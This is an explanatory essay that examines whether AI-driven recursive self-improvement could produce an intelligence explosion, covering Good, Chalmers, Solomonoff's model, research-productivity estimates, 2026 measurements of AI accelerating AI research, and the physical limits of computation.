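AI research differs from most other work in that its products can help with further research. A company that has trained a new model can use it the same day to help develop the next one. If that help is large enough, the result is an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, each step faster or larger than the last. The amount of help needed depends on how quickly AI research gets harder as it advances.

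### Good's argument in three premises

I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the passage Sandberg quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

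Good's definition implies that the machine is better than people at designing machines, but not that anyone can build it or that its successor would be much of an improvement. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that Good's idea was mainly about how the explosion begins.

Chalmers, whose case for brain emulation came from the same 2010 article, turned the idea into an argument with three premises:

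1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as a human.
2. If there is such an AI, there will be one more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is an AI more intelligent than any human, there will be one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, always on the condition that nothing gets in the way.

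The first premise is stronger than the loop requires, because an AI might be very good at AI research without having human-level intelligence in general. AI systems in 2026 can help to prove famous theorems but still miscount objects in a picture, so critics can fairly deny that they have it. The loop would stop at this stage only if AI lacked something that research requires, such as judgement about which experiments are worth running.

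For the second premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls an *extendible method*, one that people can improve to get better results. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can produce a superhuman child by trying harder. Brain emulation might have the same limit, except that an emulation could run faster. Training a neural network looks extendible, because more data, more computing power and better algorithms have kept improving the results. Programs can also learn from whether they won a game or whether a proof passed the checker, so they are less likely to level off at the human level than if they learned only from human writing.

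### Does a cleverer designer build a much cleverer machine?

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, then after fifty steps the latest machine is 117 times as capable as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the machines never become more than about 21 percent more capable than the first. Each machine improves on its designer in both cases, so Good's argument applies equally to both.

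Chalmers thought the gains would more likely grow than shrink. His example was Alan Turing, whose design ability was not enormously greater than an average person's, yet he contributed far more by helping to create the computer. But Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result about computation in the same year as Turing, and Emil Post independently described a very similar machine, which weakens the example by suggesting that the state of the field mattered as well as Turing's talent.

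The philosopher David Thorstad attacks this premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks a claim of sustained, accelerating growth needs very strong evidence and gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. One slow step can hold up a process even after its other steps have become fast. Physical resources run out. And in fields such as chess, exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

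The last reason depends on the measuring scale. In chess ratings, each extra 400 points between two players multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. A steady gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in that ratio, and the data don't show which description is right for intelligence. In any case, the loop depends on how much useful research the machines do, which has to be measured separately. Thorstad's point that ideas are getting harder to find is a much stronger objection to the argument, and it can be quantified.

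Chalmers also listed obstacles unrelated to design, including disasters, deliberate prevention and unwillingness to continue. He considered unwillingness the most likely to stop an explosion. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter agrees in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), though he doesn't think it very likely, because technology and market forces are hard to resist. It looks a little more likely now than in 2012. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and not pass each one until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight.

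### What an observer would see

Yudkowsky gave a version of the argument that uses only speed, which Hutter calls the most compelling. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems as capable as people take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Hutter remarks that Moore's law therefore implies its own breakdown, through acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

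The series assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. If every doubling also needed six months in a chip factory, the time between doublings would shrink towards six months but never below it. Growth would be fast, but it would be exponential and would not reach infinity in a finite time.

Hutter's own objection is that faster is not the same as more intelligent. He imagines a society of minds living inside a computer. If the computer and everything in that world speed up together, the inhabitants notice nothing, but people outside see the activity become too fast to follow. They might record it and play it back in slow motion for a while, but the backlog would grow. Eventually they might not even recognise it as thought, because a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

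He argues that if the machines only rearrange a fixed amount of matter into better computers, outsiders would see something like an odd physical process. If the machines keep taking over new matter, outsiders would have to compete with them for resources and would probably lose. He concludes that outsiders would not see a true singularity of intelligence in either case, only a speed-up and perhaps a rise in intelligence up to a certain point.

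But people can often check an answer they could not have found. A small program can verify a proof of millions of lines, and anyone can see whether a new drug cures the patient. Outsiders could therefore keep measuring the machines' abilities long after they stopped understanding the machines' thoughts, at least while the machines kept working on human problems. Hutter's argument works better against infinite intelligence than against intelligence that is merely far beyond ours.

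### Solomonoff's model

The first person to put the loop into equations was Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, in 1985. Let C be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumed that society spends money on AI at a constant rate R, which adds machines to the community at the speed

C′ = R·x

and that computing per dollar improves in proportion to the size of the community:

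x′/x = k·C

Both C and x start at 1, at the moment when machines reach roughly human ability. If computing per dollar doubles every four years at that point, the constant k is about 0.173. Combining the equations gives

C′ = k·(C² − 1)/2 + R

The C² makes growth hyperbolic. With R = 1, so that the first year's spending would buy about as much research capacity as the whole existing community, C becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. With R = 0.1 it takes 11 years, and with R = 0.01 about 21. (Sandberg prints slightly higher figures, but integrating the equation gives these.)

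The model's timeline depends only weakly on spending, since spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long. Early growth also gives little sign of what follows. At the lowest rate of spending, the community takes 15 years to double, and for the first decade it grows more slowly than many ordinary fields. It reaches ten times its original size about five years after doubling, and infinity a little more than a year after that.

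Solomonoff's second equation is the doubtful one because it assumes that research never gets harder. If the community becomes ten times as large, computing improves ten times as fast, no matter how much people have already discovered.

### The condition that decides it

A slightly more general equation lets research get harder. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research labour:

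A′ = A^φ·L^λ

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects further progress. A high φ means that discoveries help with later ones, and a low or negative φ means that they mostly use up the easy ideas. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work.

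When people do all the research, L depends on how many of them there are and the equation says nothing about an explosion. Now suppose AI does the research, and the amount of research labour it supplies is proportional to A. Then L can be replaced by A, and apart from a constant the equation becomes

A′ = A^(φ+λ)

This is the growth law from the beginning, with φ + λ in place of the single exponent. Growth accelerates if φ + λ is above 1, is exponential if it equals 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is 1.2, each doubling therefore takes 87 percent as long as the last, and if it is 0.8, each takes 15 percent longer. If the first doubling takes a year in each case, the later doublings take the following times.

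| Doubling of A | φ + λ = 1.2 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5th | 7 months | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| 20th | 26 days | 1 year | 14 years |
| Total for all 20 | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

Twenty doublings are roughly a millionfold improvement. The time this takes differs by more than a factor of ten across the three histories, but their second doublings differ by only about three months. The histories would therefore be hard to tell apart from early data, as with the curves for technology in general.

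Even the progress in the middle column would be extraordinary by historical standards, and so would the first few rows of the last column, so a loop that eventually slows down can still produce a great deal of progress first.

### What chips show about harder ideas

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns to research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it. For Moore's law, the growth rate stayed at about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to the 2010s while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved roughly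 every 13 years.

Thorstad and many economists take this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. It certainly refutes Solomonoff's second equation, which predicts that chips would have been improving 18 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, but it doesn't imply that φ + λ is below 1.

When technology grows at a steady rate, the equation for A′ implies that

λ/(1 − φ) = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

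Researchers usually call this ratio r. When φ is below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ does. An 18-fold rise over four decades is about 7 percent a year, so for chips r is 35 divided by 7, or about 5. Ideas got harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated sharply. For the whole economy, Bloom and his colleagues' estimates imply an r of about a third, well below the threshold of 1.

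Solomonoff's model can show how much the difference matters. Suppose computing per dollar, x, gets harder to improve at the rate Bloom and his colleagues found for chips, so that x′/x = k·C·x^(−0.2).

| Spending rate R | Years to infinity, Solomonoff's model | Years to infinity with harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 31.7 |

The infinity still occurs, but later. It would disappear only if the 0.2 rose to 1 or more, which is the case where r falls to 1.

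A figure of 5 for chips is still probably too high. Chipmakers also spent far more on factories over those decades, and design software ran on ever faster computers, so the researchers whom Bloom and his colleagues counted did not produce all the progress. Denser chips also have to be manufactured before they can provide extra researchers. Finally, the figure describes a period that was already ending when the data stopped.

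### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows the returns to research, because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. They were thinking mainly of the brain. They assumed that software as intelligent as a person would require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition, and they saw no sign that progress towards it was accelerating.

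Kurzweil replied that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because the part of the genome that specifies it would compress to a few tens of megabytes. But the genome doesn't directly describe the finished brain, so its size is a poor guide to how hard the brain is to understand.

Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience but wrong that AI would have to wait for it. Engineers trained today's systems without understanding human cognition or the systems themselves. A version of the complexity brake could still apply to AI research. The condition on φ + λ treats φ as constant, so ideas get harder to find at a steady rate. If each improvement in a training method interacted with all the earlier ones, φ might fall as the field advanced, and a self-improvement loop that began above the threshold could drop below it, though nobody has enough data to detect this.

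### Estimates for AI software

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes feedback loops in AI software, chip design and chip production. The software loop is the classic case and would be the quickest, because a better algorithm needs no new factory. Much of the work on it comes from Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask what happens once AI systems can do all AI research while the number of chips stays the same. They conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Their evidence is an estimate of r, which they get by comparing how fast AI algorithms have become more efficient with how fast research effort has grown.

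These estimates are very uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports figures for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and all three ranges include values above and below 1. A good deal of the probability lies above that threshold, but according to the article, researchers have only poor measures of the inputs and outputs of AI research. The article proposes experiments to address this. A company could, for instance, vary the number of researchers or the computing power it gives to comparable projects, instead of inferring their effect from history.

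In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Their model does not independently support the earlier argument because, as they say, both rely heavily on the same set of estimates from 2024.

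The estimates of r may be too high because many algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with three times as many. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, though, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms would then be due to the increase in computing power, which would not occur in an explosion confined to software.

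Davidson thinks this makes little difference in practice, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, which leaves little time for their computing power to grow. He is guessing about how they work, and he asks them to publish the data. With the invented numbers, the correction would lower r by about a quarter. That would not matter for chips, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 for software to 0.9.

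Another difficulty is that much of the progress may come from data rather than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined 44-fold gain, or a doubling about every thirteen months. Their models used around a millionth of the computing power of a large modern training run, so the study would have missed algorithms that work only at scale. If the result holds for large models, an AI that excelled at inventing algorithms would speed up only the smaller part of this progress, unless it was equally good at finding or writing training data.

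### Would scarce computing power stop the loop?

Researchers need computers as well as ideas, since they usually have to run an experiment to find out whether a new algorithm works. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this bottleneck, along with the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. In their summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, they answer that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less computation, so both could keep getting faster on the same hardware.

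The disagreement becomes clearer if the equation includes K, the amount of experimenting that the computers allow:

A′ = A^φ·L^λ·K^κ

Suppose all three exponents are 0.4. If experiments keep needing as much computing power as before, K is fixed and only φ and λ count. They total 0.8, so the loop follows the slow column of the earlier table. If better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs in proportion to A, then K grows with A and κ counts too. That brings the total to 1.2, and the loop explodes. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Algorithms that show their value only at full scale hinder the loop for this reason too, because each test uses a great deal of computing power.

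This equation also assumes that more labour can partly make up for a lack of computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, companies could easily substitute one for the other. But when they allowed for the growing size of the largest AI models, extra researchers without extra computing power added almost nothing. The data cover too few companies and years to settle which result is right.

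### Has AI already sped up AI research?

Until 2026, people in this debate had to infer the effect of AI researchers from that of human researchers. That year, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October directly studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined internal performance data, staffing and the computing power used in training, and interviewed about 15 employees.

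The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power could not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much real research.

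METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it under its right to withhold confidential information, so readers cannot check the most important part of the case. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that models from July had already passed the company's early warning threshold for AI R&D acceleration, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

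Doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates the increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Part of the progress comes from adding computing power, which AI did not accelerate, so the research part must have sped up by two to three times. Research also needs experiments, and if they matter as much as labour, labour has to grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Easy ideas have also been running out faster since the acceleration began, which brings her best guess to about ten times.

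Anthropic's staff estimate the figure at about 12, which agrees well, but people are poor judges of this. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers who used the AI tools of the time took 19 percent longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20 percent faster. The tools are far better now, but there is less reason to think that people's estimates have improved.

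Cotra notes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By her figures, however, ten times the labour produced only about twice the progress. The study shows that AI labour has a substantial effect, so λ is well above zero. An explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which would show up as a speed-up that keeps growing as the models improve.

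Data on this are only starting to appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), concedes that the models Anthropic has released could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out and bring the estimated speed-up to 1.9. But a lasting shift to a faster steady rate would not mean that the rate keeps rising.

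A rival explanation appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that change to AI assistants, because they were not yet good enough. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models rose similarly in late 2025. On this reading, each company's progress sped up once, for the same reason, but Anthropic's did so later.

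METR allows for some of this, since it gives other causes a larger role in late 2025 than now. A new training method should raise the pace once, whereas feedback should keep raising it, so another year of data would help a great deal in distinguishing the two explanations.

### Measuring the models themselves

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because developers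 had not been training for those conditions.

The index can show that the pace has changed, but not why. It also has no natural unit. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 160 to 170, so whether progress is "twice as fast" depends partly on the statistical model behind the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

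Language models can also be measured without tests. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or fragment of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes a score for these predictions, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published these scores for its models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct fragments rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 percent for that model.

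Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.70 and below. At the recent pace, a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months. He also thinks that AI might bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. That would be the most direct form of the feedback loop, since AI would be improving how AI is trained.

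Much of the seven-fold figure may come from how slow the earlier period was, which would weaken it as evidence of feedback. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had trouble making its pretraining runs larger for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power arrived together. A line fitted across such a catch-up would bend sharply even if AI had contributed nothing. The code sample was also small, and a change in how the models divide text into fragments may have affected the scores.

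OpenAI did not publish the plot of loss against computing power that Raschka would like to see, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has given a partial answer for his company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. This suggests that better methods were an important source of progress, though people could have found them without help from AI.

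Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. Because loss can stay flat while models improve quickly, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it is a good measure of one part of the loop but a poor measure of the whole.

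Neither the index nor the loss shows what is holding research back. If AI raises L quickly while K stays much the same, the bottleneck moves from having ideas to testing them. A biologist with untested hypotheses has to wait for cells to grow, and an AI researcher has to wait for chips. A better algorithm can let the AI researcher run more experiments on the same chips.

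## Turning matter into computers: the physical limits

Better algorithms can get more research out of the same chips, but if growth continued long enough, it would need more matter and better ways of using it. In the last of Kurzweil's six epochs, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy around it to compute as well as physics allows. According to The Kurzweil Library's chapter, the "dumb" matter of the universe eventually turns into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", which Kurzweil calls the universe waking up. In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec had already imagined a civilisation that expands from the Sun, turns lifeless matter into mind, and might eventually convert the whole universe into one thinking being.

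Cosmologists usually forecast the future of the universe without considering the effects of intelligent life. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) called this a mistake, because intelligence can steer physical forces without breaking any law of nature. For example, he expected engineers to destroy an asteroid heading for Earth. The modest version of this claim has held up well, since NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid in 2022 and measurably changed its orbit. But that asteroid was only about 160 metres across, far smaller than the galaxies that would be reorganised in the sixth epoch.

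### Computing, thinking and waking up

Writers on the subject call the material of the sixth epoch *computronium*, meaning matter arranged to compute as much as physics allows. Nobody has made any, and the word doesn't refer to a particular substance. The idea that computronium could wake the universe up combines the claims that matter can compute, that someone could make it think, and that the universe would then be a mind.

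The most secure claim is that matter can compute. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd explains that almost any physical system whose parts interact controllably can in principle run any program. Even the electrical force between two charged particles is enough for a basic logical operation. In a later article, *The universe as quantum computer* (2013), Lloyd distinguishes between whether the universe can compute and whether computing is all it does. He answers the first question with a "maybe", because a computer in the strict mathematical sense needs unlimited memory, but ordinary computers show that the laws of physics allow computing.

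Matter can compute in this sense without thinking. Lloyd estimated that two heavy atomic nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator have time for about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, but these operations only determine the outcome of the collision. Matter will think only if someone organises it in the right way and substrate independence is true. Kurzweil made a similar point about cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules, which Stephen Wolfram had used to try to explain nature's complexity. Kurzweil thought they made interesting pictures but would not produce intelligence without something like evolution. A planet made of computronium would also need suitable programs to do anything useful.

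The claim about a universal mind is the weakest, because the parts of a mind have to communicate. A signal crosses a human brain in a few thousandths of a second, whereas light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy. A signal would need tens of millions of years to cross a galaxy-wide mind as many times as it can cross a brain in one second. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, most galaxies will eventually be unable to exchange signals, so even if intelligence filled the universe, it would be divided into many separate minds.

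### Three limits on a kilogram of matter

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum cost. To erase one bit at temperature T, a computer must give off at least this much energy as heat:

energy = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd explains that if the information doesn't move to another part of the memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about a hundred million times this minimum for each eight-bit operation, although each operation involves many bits.

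Computers can avoid much of this energy use, because only steps that lose information require it. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output knows the input. An AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so someone who sees a 0 can't tell which pair went in. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps, which lose no information. In practice, computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

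Jacob Bekenstein, another physicist, found a limit on memory. A system with radius R and total energy E can store at most

bits = 2πRE ÷ (ħ·c·ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and c is the speed of light. Sandberg gives about 10⁴³ bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. The bound is very generous because it holds for anything of that size and energy, however strange. Lloyd estimated what a kilogram could store in a volume of one litre if all its mass turned into radiation, and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

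Lloyd's own limit is on speed. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which gets shorter as the system's energy rises. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

operations per second = 2E ÷ (πħ)

A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy (E = mc²), which limits a one-kilogram computer to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the computer into more processors doesn't raise this limit, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

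### How many doublings are left?

Estimates of the human brain's capacity vary, but 10¹⁵ operations a second is a common one. A computer that starts there and keeps doubling in speed reaches Lloyd's ceiling after

log₂(5.4 × 10⁵⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵) ≈ 119 doublings

A one-kilogram computer that started with the brain's estimated capacity and doubled it every year would reach the physical limit in little more than a century. If the brain's real capacity were a hundred times higher or lower, that time would change by less than seven years.

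The ceiling may also be lower than Lloyd thought. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts it a thousand times lower for computers that work in parallel and a billion times lower for those that work one step at a time. The table includes both figures and Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stays solid. The last column uses the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for AI chips' performance per dollar, as a rough guide to a more realistic pace.

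| Ceiling for one kilogram | Operations per second | Doublings from 10¹⁵ | Years at one doubling a year | Years at one every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10⁴⁰ | 83 | 83 | 141 |
| Gravitational limit, one step at a time | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 89 | 89 | 151 |
| Gravitational limit, in parallel | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 109 | 109 | 185 |
| Lloyd's ceiling | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 119 | 119 | 202 |

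If two estimates of the physical limit on computing differ by a factor of a billion, the dates they imply for reaching it differ by only 30 doubling times. Exponential growth in the computing power of a kilogram of matter can last a century or two at most, and doubly exponential growth would end sooner. Kurzweil's own estimate is about the same. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and thought it highly unlikely that progress would continue at its historical pace long enough to reach his limit.

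### Why Lloyd's machine is not a design

Lloyd worked out what the laws of physics rule out, but he did not show that everything they allow could be built. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary laptop is locked up in the mass of its atoms and is not used for computing. His "ultimate laptop" would have to convert all of that mass into energy and control the result precisely. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

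Cooling the machine would be even harder. Lloyd calculated that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, through the surface of a one-litre box. He concluded that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

A kilogram of ordinary matter is a better guide to what computronium might be. It has about 10²⁵ nuclei, and Lloyd saw no physical reason why each could not store a bit. Experimental quantum computers already store bits on single atoms and flip them as fast as quantum mechanics allows for the tiny energies involved. But these machines had only a few bits when Lloyd was writing, and controlling 10²⁵ bits would be much harder. Getting information in and out would also be difficult. At a trillion bits a second,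 reading just 10²³ bits one after another would take more than 3,000 years.

### Growth at the speed of light

Once every kilogram computes as much as it can, a civilisation can get more computing power only by using more kilograms. If nothing travels faster than light, then after t years of expansion it can have reached at most a sphere with volume

V = (4/3)·π·c³·t³

Sandberg describes this cubic growth. A sphere's volume doubles when its radius grows by 26 percent. At a constant speed, an expansion that has lasted 100 years therefore needs another 26 years to double in volume, and one that has lasted a million years needs another 260,000.

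Even cubic growth is too optimistic, because matter is not spread evenly. Kurzweil forecast in 2002 that intelligence would saturate the solar system in the 22nd century. If computing power had doubled every year until then, keeping up that pace would require roughly a thousandfold increase over the next decade. Even at the speed of light, expansion could reach only about a dozen other stars in that time, increasing the available matter roughly tenfold. Once the expansion filled the thickness of the Milky Way's disc, it could spread only sideways, and the number of stars reached would grow with the square of time. After that, it would have to cross 2.5 million light-years of nearly empty space to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

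An intelligence explosion could therefore be very fast on Earth and still be followed by growth of a fraction of a percent a year. On the scale of the universe, successive epochs would get longer instead of shorter.

### Could anything go faster?

Kurzweil hoped to avoid this slowdown. He reasoned that computing capacity was growing at least a thousandfold every decade, so it would grow by a factor of 10⁹⁰ in 300 years. Lloyd had estimated that the universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, so Kurzweil concluded that we could saturate it within 300 years if light speed is not a limit. At the pace of AI chips since 2023, the same growth would take about 500 years. The larger problem is that the extrapolation assumes growth can continue at the same rate when the next supply of matter is billions of light-years away, which the speed of light prevents.

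He offered two hints that the speed of light might not be an absolute limit. One was quantum entanglement, in which measurements on two distant particles give matching results with no delay. As he acknowledged, each result is random, so nobody can use entanglement to send a message. The other was wormholes, hypothetical short cuts through space. The equations of general relativity permit them, but as far as physicists know, keeping one open would take a large amount of negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce. In the usual proposals, someone also has to carry one end of the wormhole to its destination more slowly than light, so the wormhole wouldn't help anyone reach a new galaxy sooner.

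Kurzweil called all this conjecture, and argued that if a short cut exists, sufficiently intelligent beings will find it. That may be true, but it doesn't make a short cut any more likely to exist. Michael Nielsen's point about messages into the past is a good reason to think there isn't one. The sixth epoch doesn't depend on a short cut, because intelligence could spread through the galaxy without faster-than-light travel, though it would take at least 100,000 years.

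### A computer around a star

A computer powered by a whole star is the nearest thing to computronium that engineers can describe in any detail. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that catch nearly all its light. Later writers proposed filling these structures with computers.

A shell of computers around the Sun at the Earth's distance would settle at about 120 °C. At that temperature, by Landauer's formula, the Sun's whole output would be enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. A wider shell would be cooler, so each erasure would take less energy. At 100 times the distance, the temperature in kelvins would be a tenth as high, and the shell could erase ten times as many bits a second. But a signal would need 28 hours to cross it, compared with 17 minutes for the smaller shell, so a designer would have to choose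 between more thinking in total and faster thinking.

Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram of matter is thousands of times more operations per second than the shell's 10⁴⁷ erasures. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since reversible operations need no erasure. Still, a civilisation that had to power and cool its computers by ordinary means could use all the energy from a star without getting close to the physical limit on how much its matter could compute.

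### Thinking slowly for ever

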